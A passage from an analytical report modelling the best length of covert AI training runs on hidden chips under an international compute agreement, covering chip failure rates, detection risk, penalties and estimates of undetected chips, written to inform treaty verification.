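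A covert programme could be in this position if smugglers kept delivering chips but its engineers had to fix the size of the cluster before training began. Its stock is unlikely to grow 2.8-fold a year, though. Suppose instead that equal numbers of identical chips arrive every month, and that training starts after S years of collecting them. Effective compute is then proportional to S × L × e^(g_S S), and the best run length is

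L = 1 / (g_S + 1/S)

This derivation and the formulas below for fixed and failing stocks are original. If methods improve 3x a year, a programme that has collected chips for two years should train for 7.5 months, or 9.2 months if later deliveries could join the run. After four years, these rise to 8.9 and 9.9 months because each delivery adds a smaller share to the stock. Being unable to add chips shortens the best run by a month or two, but makes no difference once deliveries stop.

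### A fixed stock

If the programme already has all the chips it will ever have, only its training method can improve. Its effective compute by the end date T is

F(S) = N × H × U × e^(g_S S) × (T − S)

where N, H and U are constants. Setting the derivative to zero, as before, gives

L = 1/g_S

An open developer's limit is 1/(g_H + g_S), because waiting brings both better chips (g_H) and better methods (g_S). A programme that cannot get better chips gains only from better methods, so its limit is 1/g_S. If methods improve 3x a year, the limit rises from 8.6 months to 10.9. The change is small because most of the benefit of waiting came from better methods.

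When methods improve slowly, losing access to new chips extends the longest worthwhile run much more. If methods improve 1.3x a year, the limit is 21 months for a developer who can still buy better chips and 3.8 years for a programme with a fixed stock. If methods stop improving, the programme has no limit, because it gains nothing by waiting. Steven Byrnes's estimate of recent progress in core learning methods, which leaves out better data and software tuning, is roughly 1.3x a year, so this rate does not require a slowdown.

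At 3x a year, a one-year run on a fixed stock of chips achieves over 99 per cent of the maximum effective compute. At 1.3x, it achieves only 55 per cent, so a programme would need a longer run to reach the maximum.

These limits assume that the programme keeps the method it started with. If it could freely adopt every new method during the run, it should start at once, even when methods improve 3x a year, because starting early would add computation without tying the programme to an old method. In practice, only some improvements can be applied to a half-trained model, so 1/g_S is too short a limit for a programme that is good at updating its models.

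### What a research slowdown does

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research so that better methods do not undermine its cap on training runs. But slower research also makes longer covert runs worthwhile.

If progress falls from 3x a year to 1.3x, the best run on a fixed stock of chips lasts 4.2 times as long and uses 4.2 times as many FLOP. Inspectors who assumed that no secret run would last more than a year would underestimate how much computation the missing chips could do.

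The slowdown would still leave the state worse off. Suppose that it hides its chips when the agreement begins and wants the best possible model four years later. If training methods improve 3x a year, it should wait just over three years and then train for 10.9 months. That run is equivalent to using all the chips for 27 years with the methods available at the beginning. If methods improve 1.3x a year, it should start after about two months and train for 3.8 years, which is equivalent to only four years with the original methods. The slowdown therefore cuts effective compute almost sevenfold, even though the longer run uses far more FLOP.

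The limit here depends on g_S, the rate at which the programme's own methods improve. If researchers elsewhere keep publishing, a covert programme can copy their work, and its g_S may be close to the world's. The programme then has good reason to delay its run, and the limit stays near 10.9 months. If publication stops, g_S falls to the rate its own scientists can achieve.

Secret research would also use some of the hidden chips. If the programme set aside a fifth of its chips for experiments, its training run would lose a fifth of its compute, whatever its length. The best run length would change only if the experiments led to faster progress. If the programme had few chips and no published research to copy, its rate of progress, g_S, could be well below that of leading companies today.

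### Allowing for broken chips

Suppose that chips break permanently at a rate δ while they are in use, but not in storage. After t years of training, N × e^(−δt) of them still work. Over a run of length L, the stock does work proportional to

N × (1 − e^(−δL)) / δ

instead of N × L. Multiplying by the efficiency of the method and setting the derivative with respect to the start date to zero gives g_S = δ / (e^(δL) − 1), or

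L = ln(1 + δ/g_S) / δ

Chip failures shorten the longest worthwhile run because fewer chips are still working in its later months. At a failure rate of 9 per cent a year, the longest worthwhile run falls from 10.9 months to 10.5 if methods improve 3x a year, and from 3.8 years to 3.3 if they improve 1.3x a year.

| Progress in methods | Developer who can buy newer chips | Fixed stock, no failures | Fixed stock, 9% a year fail | Fixed stock, 30% a year fail |
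|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 8.6 months | 10.9 months | 10.5 months | 9.7 months |
| 2x a year | 12 months | 17 months | 16 months | 14 months |
| 1.5x a year | 17 months | 2.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.3x a year | 21 months | 3.8 years | 3.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.1x a year | 2.5 years | 10.5 years | 7.4 years | 4.7 years |
| None | 3.3 years | No limit | No limit | No limit |

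Even at 30 per cent a year, every limit on run length for a developer with a fixed stock of chips is longer than the limit for one who can buy newer chips.

If methods do not improve at all, the programme should train for as long as any chips still work. But if chips fail at 9 per cent a year, the stock can never do more than about 11 years' worth of computing at its original rate (1/0.09). At 30 per cent, the maximum is 3.3 years' worth.

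Deterioration in storage has the opposite effect, because the programme loses chips while it waits. If chips fail at the same rate in storage as in use, the limit becomes −ln(1 − δ/g_S) / δ. At 9 per cent a year, this is 11.4 months for methods that improve 3x a year and 4.7 years for methods that improve 1.3x. Idle chips probably last longer than working ones, so the real limit should lie between this result and the one for chips that don't deteriorate in storage.

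### Interruptions are not dead chips

The 9 per cent figure has appeared in the press. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* gives it as the annual failure rate in a Meta study of its Llama model. It matches a calculation from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports on 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions on up to 16,384 H100s. It traced 148 of these to faulty GPUs and 72 to the high-bandwidth memory attached to them. Scaled up to a year, that is

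(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 = 9.1 per cent

But this counts interruptions, and many chips work again after a restart. A chip that fails repeatedly also counts more than once. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work, but more than three chips may have died, since automatic systems can replace a broken machine with a spare.

Epoch AI's figure of one failure per 50,000 hours comes from dividing Meta's total chip-hours by all 419 interruptions, including software bugs and network faults. It therefore does not mean that an H100 lasts six years.

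Interruptions reduce training time, which lowers utilisation. If they take the same share of every month, the run loses the same share of its compute whatever its length, so the best run length does not change and δ should include only permanent losses.

Interruption rates also vary widely between clusters. The table converts five clusters' records to a common unit, assuming eight chips per server where a study counts servers.

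| Cluster | Period | Interruptions or failures per chip per year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 training, 16,384 H100s | 54 days | 0.17 |
| Meta, later training job, about 32,000 GPUs | Not given | 0.10 |
| Meta, research cluster, 16,000 A100s | 11 months | 0.30 |
| Meta, research cluster, 8,000 A100s | 11 months | 0.11 |
| Korean cluster, 504 B200s | 55 days | 0.22 |

The second row comes from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). For this job, the two categories behind the 9 per cent figure come to only about 3 per cent a year. Meta's engineers had fixed some recurring faults and become quicker to isolate malfunctioning chips. Isolating a chip prevents interruptions but still removes the chip from the run, so 3 per cent is not a reliable loss rate either. A few machines can also inflate the count. In this job, all 37 interruptions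 from corrupted calculations came from seven servers.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) studied the two research clusters. On the larger one, the failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per thousand server-days over the 11 months. A driver bug caused many of the failures in late 2023, and bad network links on a few servers caused another peak in 2024. New automatic checks also raised the apparent rate by detecting faults that had gone unnoticed. These swings are therefore weak evidence of how quickly chips wear out.

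### How many chips are lost for good

Kokolis and colleagues distinguish passing faults, such as a memory error, from permanent ones that need repair or replacement by the manufacturer. Other studies show that many faults are passing. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, cites earlier findings that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs. The remaining failures were not all permanent, because some chips only need a reset.

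Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failures on the Korean cluster, ten of which produced an Nvidia error code. Nvidia's guidance is to restart the program in two of those ten cases, reset the chip in six and reboot the server in two. None of these codes by itself requires a new chip, although a fault that keeps coming back may.

The best evidence on replacement comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 855 days of records from its 848 A40 and A100 chips, which logged 63,253 errors. More than half were memory errors of one type, and one chip produced 99 per cent of those. Cui and colleagues think operators probably replaced the chips with the most serious memory faults, at most ten in total, or about half a per cent a year. The full loss rate must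 be higher, because other parts of a chip can fail too, and Delta's chips were busy only about half the time.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a much higher loss rate of 30 per cent a year. That rate is based on Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran from 2012 to 2019. Its chips lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, though replacements fitted in 2017 lasted longer.

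The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the Titan records differently. In the best-cooled part of each cabinet, more than 95 per cent of the chips survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from over 90 per cent in the coolest positions to just over 60 per cent in the warmest, or losses of about 2 to 9 per cent a year. If the 2.8-year average covers only chips that failed, it overstates the loss rate by leaving out the survivors. But Goedecke's figures leave out the hotter parts of the cabinets, where more chips failed.

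Goedecke also traces the widely repeated claim that AI chips last "three years at most" to a remark by an anonymous Google engineer, probably in a paid interview. He counters with a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired an A100 server. Neither statement is strong evidence. If every chip failed after exactly three years of use, the 10.9-month limit would not change, but the 3.8-year limit would fall to three years.

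A permanent loss rate of between 1 and 9 per cent a year therefore seems more likely than 30. The records for H100s and B200s cover only weeks or months, too short a time to show how these chips age. That uncertainty hardly affects a ten-month run, but it matters for a run lasting several years and for anyone who hopes that hidden chips will wear out. At 9 per cent a year, half the stock would still work after almost eight years of constant use, and at 3 per cent, after 23 years.

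### Spare chips and parts

Ordinary developers need few spare chips because they can replace the ones they use. Epoch AI calculates that a cluster of a million chips could run with about 0.3 per cent in reserve if replacements took a day. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), a paper on training with failed chips, assumes three to five days and adds that this may be too short for hardware in high demand. A covert programme that could not get replacements would have to hide all its spares at the start.

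Smaller clusters keep larger reserves for their size. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 60 servers, with four in reserve, that had hardware trouble almost every week. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for 60 in use. Cui and colleagues estimate that large jobs need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity. These reserves mostly cover machines that will return after a reset or repair, so they are a poor guide to how many chips a covert programme would lose permanently.

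If training can continue with fewer chips, the programme should use the whole stock from the first day and let it shrink. The formula for failing chips assumes this. Salpekar and colleagues have shown that it is practical, at least for short absences. In their system, several groups of chips train copies of the model and regularly combine the results. When a chip fails, its group drops out while the others keep training. In a test with 98,000 chips, this cut the stoppage after a failure from ten minutes to three. Experiments with 256 chips showed no significant loss of model quality.

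A less skilled team might have to keep the cluster at a constant size and hold the rest of its stock in reserve. The best run length then satisfies

g_S × L × (1 + δL) = 1

At a failure rate of 9 per cent a year, the longest worthwhile run is 10.1 months if methods improve 3x a year and 3.0 years if they improve 1.3x a year. The three-year run would need 27 spares for every 100 chips in use.

A broken chip can also put working ones out of action. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* describes how large runs divide each layer of a model among a tightly connected group of chips, so one failure reduces what the whole group can do. The programme would then lose capacity faster than it lost chips, unless its engineers could rearrange the working chips into complete groups.

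Other parts are less of a problem. Only 21 of Meta's 419 interruptions came from server components such as disks, power supplies and network cards, and another 35 from switches and cables. A state could take many of these parts from damaged servers or buy them without revealing what they were for. Repairing the chips would be harder, because sending one back to the manufacturer could reveal the programme to inspectors who track chips.

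### Moving and halted frontiers

All these limits compare a run with other runs the same programme could have made by the same date. They do not show how the resulting model would compare with everyone else's.

If developers elsewhere continue as before, a programme with a fixed stock of chips falls behind however long its runs are. It may be able to copy published methods, but it cannot match the growth in other developers' computing power. Training compute for notable models has grown 4.1x a year, and at that rate their runs would be 17 times as large in two years. A longer covert run would not close that gap, because a run longer than 1/g_S has less effective compute than one that starts later.

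Competition also leads companies to retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited power can earn more by giving the electricity to newer chips. A financial analyst quoted by Gulf News expects chips to lose 85 to 90 per cent of their market value in three to four years. Epoch AI defines a chip's "frontier lifespan" as the time from its release until developers last used it to train one of the ten largest models. All three depend on better chips arriving, and none measures when a chip stops working. If an agreement halted progress, old chips could remain useful until they broke.

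In a halted world, a covert programme might care more about how soon it could reach a dangerous level of capability than about a particular end date. Suppose this level takes 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, the size of Grok-3's training run. If the programme had 5,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, started now and lost no chips to failure, it would need 5.6 years.

If the methods available to the programme improved 3x a year, it could wait 20 months, train for 10.9 months and finish after 2.6 years. If they improved 1.3x a year, it would do best to wait 18 months and train for 3.8 years. It would finish after 5.3 years, only about four months sooner than if it had started at once. With no progress in methods, it should start immediately, and the run would take 5.6 years. A chip failure rate of 9 per cent a year would extend that to 7.8 years, and at 30 per cent the chips would wear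 out before the model reached the required level.

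## How the risk of being caught changes the best run length

The longer a covert programme trains, the more time inspectors have to find it. If discovery ends the run and leaves the state with nothing, this risk favours a shorter run. With a fixed stock of chips and methods that improve 3x a year, the best run lasts 10.9 months if there is no risk of discovery. A 50 per cent chance of discovery per year of training cuts this to 6.7 months. Risks that arise before training begins have less effect on run length. There is little evidence on how large any of these risks are.

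### Risk that exists only during training

The detection rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that inspectors discover a programme that they have not yet found. If λ is constant, the chance of training for L years without discovery is e^(−λL). A yearly chance of discovery p corresponds to

λ = −ln(1 − p)

so 20, 50 and 90 per cent a year correspond to rates of 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30.

Suppose that inspectors can find the chips only while they are training a model, and that the state loses everything if they do. The expected effective compute at the end date T is then the effective compute of a completed run multiplied by the chance of completing it:

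F(S) = N × H × U × e^(g_S S) × (T − S) × e^(−λ(T − S))

The maximum is where g_S − 1/(T − S) + λ = 0, which gives

L = 1 / (g_S + λ)

Starting a month later gives the programme a better method and one month less in which inspectors might find it. These are separate reasons to wait, so the rate at which methods improve and the rate of detection add together. This formula and the other calculations of detection risk below are original to this report.

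| Yearly chance of discovery | Best run, methods improving 3x a year | Chance of discovery during that run | Best run, methods improving 1.3x a year | Chance of discovery during that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 months | 0% | 45.7 months | 0% |
| 5% | 10.4 months | 4% | 38.3 months | 15% |
| 20% | 9.1 months | 16% | 24.7 months | 37% |
| 50% | 6.7 months | 32% | 12.6 months | 52% |
| 90% | 3.5 months | 49% | 4.7 months | 59% |

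The risk of detection shortens the best run most when research is slow. Slowing research progress from 3x to 1.3x a year lengthens the best run by almost three years if there is no risk of discovery, but by little more than a month if the yearly chance is 90 per cent. Inspectors who can reliably find running chips therefore have less reason to worry that restrictions on research will encourage long secret runs. If methods do not improve at all, the best run has no limit without a risk of detection. With that risk, it lasts 1/λ, which is 4.5 years at a yearly chance of 20 per cent and 17 months at 50 per cent.

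Expected effective compute still falls gradually as a run extends past the best length. A run of length L achieves x × e^(1−x) of the maximum, as before, but x is now (g_S + λ)L. If the yearly chance of being caught is 50 per cent, a two-year run achieves 27 per cent of the maximum when methods improve 3x a year, and 77 per cent when they improve 1.3x a year. A state with some other reason to train for two years might accept the 23 per cent loss in the second case.

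Expected effective compute is also a questionable measure of what a state wants. It treats a one-in-ten chance of a model with ten units of effective compute as equal to the certainty of a model with one. If a model's value grows more slowly than its effective compute, in proportion to effective compute raised to a power a below 1, the best run length becomes

L = 1 / (g_S + λ/a)

If a is 0.5, a model needs four times the effective compute to be worth twice as much. With a 50 per cent yearly chance of being caught, the best run then falls from 6.7 months to 4.8 if methods improve 3x a year, and from 12.6 months to 7.3 if they improve 1.3x. A cautious state would therefore train for less time than the table suggests. But a state that has no use for a model below a particular level of capability can't shorten the run without more chips or better methods.

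### Risk before training starts

A state faces some risks of discovery only once. Inspectors may notice that chips are missing from sales records when an agreement begins, or that a new building has no convincing purpose. If q is the chance of discovery at this stage, this risk multiplies the expected effective compute by 1 − q. The factor is the same for every start date, so it does not change the best run length, though a high q may deter the state from trying at all.

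Inspectors could also find chips stored in a warehouse or an idle data centre, so waiting for better methods may be risky too. Suppose that the rate of discovery, λ, is the same in storage as in training, and that the state can finish at any time up to a distant deadline. A year of waiting multiplies the effective compute of the eventual run by e^(g_S) and the chance of still being hidden by e^(−λ). If λ is greater than g_S, waiting lowers the expected effective compute, so the programme should start at once and train for 1/λ years.

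If methods improve by a factor of m a year, λ exceeds g_S when the yearly chance of discovery is above 1 − 1/m. This threshold is 67 per cent if methods improve 3x a year and 23 per cent if they improve 1.3x.

Below that level, the programme should wait to start the run so that it finishes at the deadline, and the best run length is 1/g_S, the same as if there were no risk. The chips can be discovered at any time until the deadline, whether or not they are working, so a shorter run does not make discovery less likely. The table compares these cases for a 50 per cent yearly chance of discovery and a deadline at least four years away.

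| When inspectors can find the chips | Methods improve 3x a year | Methods improve 1.3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the state diverts them or builds the site | Wait, then train for 10.9 months | Wait, then train for 3.8 years |
| Only during training | Wait, then train for 6.7 months | Wait, then train for 12.6 months |
| In storage and in training, at the same rate | Wait, then train for 10.9 months | Start at once and train for 17 months |

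The last row's advice to wait is a gamble. If each year of waiting makes methods 3x better and halves the chance of staying hidden, expected effective compute rises by 50 per cent a year. But after four years the programme has only a 6 per cent chance of still being hidden. A state that wanted a good chance of getting any model would start much sooner.

Chips are probably easier to find when they are training than when they are in storage. If the rate of being caught is λ in training and λ₀ in storage, and λ₀ is below g_S, the best run length is 1/(g_S + λ − λ₀), so only the extra risk from training shortens the run. For example, if methods improve 3x a year and the yearly chance of being caught is 20 per cent in storage and 50 per cent in training, the best run length is 7.7 months.

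The ability to find idle chips helps inspectors even where it makes the best run longer. In the example with slow research, it raises the best run length from 12.6 to 17 months, but the programme can no longer wait for better methods and has to use those available at the beginning.

### Unfinished models and penalties

The assumption that discovery leaves the state with nothing may be too strict. A partly trained model is still a model, and if inspectors shut down the chips but the state keeps the weights, it has lost only the rest of the run. Counting every completed day of training at full value, the expected effective compute is proportional to

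e^(g_S S) × (1 − e^(−λL)) / λ

This is the formula for a stock of chips that breaks down gradually, with the detection rate in place of the failure rate. The best run length is therefore

L = ln(1 + λ/g_S) / λ

At a 50 per cent yearly chance of discovery, if methods improve 3x a year, the best run lasts 8.5 months when the model keeps its full value after discovery and 6.7 months when discovery destroys everything. If methods improve 1.3x a year, the figures are 22 and 12.6 months. Full value is a generous assumption for a model that has had no post-training, so the true figure is likely to be between the two. An agreement that requires inspectors to secure the weights as well as the chips would shorten the run worth attempting and reduce what the state gains from it.

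A programme that trains several models one after another also keeps the finished ones if it is discovered. Only the unfinished run is at risk, so the limit on run length applies to each run separately, and inspectors cannot use it to predict when the whole programme will stop.

Penalties have the opposite effect. Suppose that discovery during training costs the state c times the value of the best run it could make without any risk, for example through sanctions or the loss of its legal chips. The best run length then satisfies

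e^(−g_S L) × (1 − (g_S + λ)L) = c × λ / (e × g_S)

If methods improve 3x a year and the yearly chance of being caught is 50 per cent, a penalty equal to the value of the run (c = 1) shortens the best run from 6.7 months to 4.4. A penalty of twice the run's value shortens it to 2.7 months, and a penalty of more than 4.3 times the run's value makes every run not worth starting. The penalty needed to deter every run is 13 times the run's value if the yearly chance of being caught is 20 per cent, and 1.3 times if it is 90 per cent.

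These multiples are somewhat too high because the calculation assigns some value even to a run of a few days. Estimating the value of the run is harder. A government that expected a decisive military advantage might value the model more than anything other states could take away, so only the chance of discovery would matter to that government.

### More chips for less time

A programme that needs a fixed amount of computation can use many chips briefly or a few chips for years. If the target takes W chip-years of work, N chips finish it in W/N years. The total exposure is then

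λ(N) × W / N

where λ(N) is the detection rate for a programme with N chips. Using more chips lowers the total risk only if λ rises less than in proportion to their number. If twice as many chips are 1.5 times as likely to give the programme away in any month, the shorter run is safer, with three-quarters of the exposure. If they are three times as likely to do so, the shorter run has one and a half times the exposure.

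A run the size of Grok-3's needs about 28,000 H100-years at 40 per cent utilisation. The table assumes that a programme with 10,000 chips has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered each year, and that methods do not improve.

| Chips | Time needed | Total risk if λ grows as the square root of N | Total risk if λ grows in proportion to N | Total risk if λ grows as N to the power 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
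| 10,000 | 2.8 years | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| 28,000 | 1 year | 31% | 46% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 3.4 months | 18% | 46% | 86% |

λ rises in proportion to the number of chips if a programme has many similar sites, inspectors find each one independently, and one discovery exposes the rest. The total risk is then the same for a short run as for a long one. If the main danger is a leak from a small group of officials who know about the whole programme, λ may hardly depend on the number of chips. If larger programmes have larger buildings, λ may jump at the size where a building becomes conspicuous.

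### What size of site can inspectors find?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, written for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping misuse at monitored sites, keeping new chips from leaving the system, and finding hidden chips that already exist. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls. Two of the eight proposed agreements they compare contain no measure for finding hidden chips.

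Their best measurement comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to identify data centres. It found every site in its sample with a power capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. It missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the difference to cooling. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chillers, although the building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. Smaller data centres have less distinctive equipment.

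Four missed sites are a small sample. A classifier that found half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so satellites might reliably find data centres well below the 10,000-chip mark. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this mark rests on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

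Inspectors who look for smaller sites also have more places to check. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, with 70 per cent confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These counts cover known data centres and may miss hidden ones. Electricity records could reveal others, because data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would also need the cooperation of the utility companies, which the suspected state may control, whereas they could use satellites without anyone's permission.

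All of this concerns sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would find it difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. These figures are a judgement, and they list the effect of deliberate concealment among the least certain parts of their analysis.

They get a rough upper limit from sales and ownership records. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Investigators who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch's catalogue of data centres covers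 only 15 per cent of the chips, although it is limited to large sites and was never meant to be complete.

### From detectability to a yearly rate

Satellite results do not directly give λ, the chance of being caught per year. They also concern the building and its cooling equipment, which are visible before training starts. If a survey finds a large site soon after the state builds it, the risk is close to one-off and does not affect how long a run should last. Missing sales records are also a one-off risk. Power use is a better guide to risk during training, because idle chips use little electricity. Whistleblowers could come forward at any stage.

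Repeated searches are also less effective than they appear, because a site that looks ordinary in one survey will probably look ordinary in the next. Suppose half of all hidden sites are easy to find, with a 90 per cent chance of being found each year, and half are hard, with a 5 per cent chance. Inspectors find 47.5 per cent of the sites in the first year. By the third year, almost all the remaining sites are hard to find, and inspectors find only 6 per cent of those left.

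A state that doesn't know whether its site is easy or hard to find should plan for a longer run than the first-year chance of discovery suggests. If that chance stayed at 47.5 per cent a year, and existed only during training, the best run for methods that improve 1.3x a year would last 13 months. With the mixture of easy and hard sites, it lasts 38 months, because a programme that goes undiscovered for the first year or so will probably stay undiscovered for several more. For methods that improve 3x a year, the best run increases only from 6.9 months to 7.6. High detection rates early in an agreement are therefore poor evidence that runs of several years are no longer a danger, particularly if the agreement has slowed research.

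### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The most detailed published estimate of the size of a covert programme is in a supplement to *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal, assuming both sides work competently. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

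The supplement's median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.75% of the 200 million that the scenario assumes will exist at the start of 2029. This is similar to Koopmanschap and Barten's rough ceiling, although the two figures are for different years and very different world totals.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* expresses the same estimate as the share of existing chips that inspectors could trace, which it puts at 98.5 per cent. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and inspectors could trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. Both sources report the views of the people who wrote the scenario, so neither independently supports the estimate, which is a forecast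 about a deal that nobody has made.

These percentages describe the one-off risk of diverting chips. The figure of 1.5 million does not account for the chance that inspectors find the programme later. In one branch of the scenario, a covert programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The authors think inspectors would very likely discover a programme of that size. They are more certain about 2040, when better tools such as lie detectors and privacy-preserving monitoring make them very confident that no covert programme remains.

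The yearly risk of discovery can be low even when discovery is nearly certain in the long run. If "very likely" means a 90 per cent chance over the eleven years from 2029 to 2040, a constant hazard rate would be 0.21 per year, equivalent to a 19 per cent chance of discovery each year. If that risk existed only during training, the best run would last 9.2 months with methods improving 3x a year and just over two years with methods improving 1.3x a year.

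A larger programme could be considerably more likely to be caught. A programme of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would fill 150 sites of 10,000 chips each. If inspectors had only a 1 per cent chance of finding each site in a year, and found sites independently, they would have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one within a year. The chance would be lower if all the sites were hard to find for the same reason.

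In the scenario, detection also improves over time, so λ is not constant. If λ rises steadily and is the same for stored and working chips, the best plan is to finish the run when λ reaches g_S. For methods that improve 3x a year, this happens when the yearly chance of discovery reaches 67 per cent. The run still lasts 1/g_S, or 10.9 months, if the programme has at least that long before then. Expecting better inspection therefore makes it best to start the run earlier, but not to shorten it. The early years of an agreement are the most dangerous, because a state that expects to be found later has a reason to train while detection is still weak.

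In *Plan A*, a list of open research questions about the scenario, Larsen (2026) says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. He thinks further work could improve the analysis a lot.

### Secret nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes provide some evidence of how long states can keep a large technical project secret. Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium in the early 1980s. International inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites throughout the decade but uncovered the full extent of the programme only after the Gulf War in 1991. Syria began building a reactor around 2001, and Israel destroyed it in 2007 before it started operating. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, within about two years of the start of construction and before its centrifuges were running.

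These three projects stayed secret for roughly ten, six and two years. Three discoveries in a combined 18 years give a detection rate of about 0.17 per year, or a 15 per cent chance of discovery each year. If a covert training run faced the same rate, and only during training, the best run would last 9.5 months if methods improved 3x a year and 28 months if they improved 1.3x a year.

Three well-known cases can't establish a detection rate. They are well known because somebody found them, which biases the estimate upwards. But foreign intelligence services may have known about a project for some time before the public did. Nuclear projects are also only loosely comparable to AI training. A reactor or enrichment plant takes years to build and leaves radioactive traces that inspectors can sample, whereas a data centre may be finished before an agreement begins and leaves none.

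The Iraqi case is the most relevant to a training run, because the inspectors were already in the country and had regular access to the sites on their list. Their visits were very unlikely to expose sites that Iraq had not declared. Inspections of declared data centres would have the same weakness, so λ for a hidden site depends on satellites, records and informants, and on whether inspectors have the right to visit undeclared sites.

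## What hidden chips could train

Published estimates of what inspectors might miss are given as numbers of chips, so the size of the training run they imply depends on how long an analyst assumes the run lasts. With 10,000 hidden H100s, a developer could complete a run three times the size of GPT-4's in six months, or one slightly larger than Grok-3's in three years.

### How many chips inspectors might miss

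The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, has published a post defending the treaty. The post's writer guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but admits that nobody knows and gives no calculation. The writer assumes a strict agreement, in which inspectors audit chip suppliers, study satellite images and power use, and protect whistleblowers. A state could still hide chips before the agreement began. It could also buy and modify gaming chips, although the writer thinks inspectors would probably notice this. The lower part of the range matches Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement that inspectors could not rule out 10,000 to 100,000 hidden chips. The upper end is a third of the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.5 million.

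The writer also expects hidden chips to break over time, but at the likely loss rates, losing half of them would take nearly eight years or more.

The evidence on smuggling is better. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, or about a third of China's total AI computing power. The 90 per cent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

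Epoch's researchers calculated this in two ways. On the export side, they added up the chips in court cases and press investigations and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90 per cent of these came from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The researchers reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of diverted chips had come to light. They based that share partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Their median estimate was 530,000.

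On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, which gave a median of 700,000 chips. Both inputs are very uncertain. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The two results are close, but they aren't independent, because some of the same cases inform both. The newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 isn't independent either, because it builds on the same earlier study of dealers that Epoch used.

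More evidence of smuggling appeared in October 2026, when Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggested $3 billion of chips had reached China through Malaysia. That is about 170,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of price to computing power in the Supermicro case. Some of these may be the chips missing from Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres, so adding the figure to Epoch's total could count them twice.

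### Why smuggling is an imperfect guide

Smugglers have to deceive American officials and chip suppliers, but they don't have to hide from the Chinese government. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and dealers advertise them online. Once the chips arrive, the buyer can run them in an ordinary data centre. A covert programme, however, would have to keep its chips hidden from inspectors inside the country for as long as it trained.

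Those inspectors would also have more powers than the officials who enforce export controls. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods describes permanent cameras, visits to count chips, and chips whose rough location can be calculated from how long their signals take to reach several distant servers. (Current chips are not secure enough to stop a capable state from faking that location.) For these reasons, Epoch's estimate probably overstates how many smuggled chips would stay hidden under an agreement.

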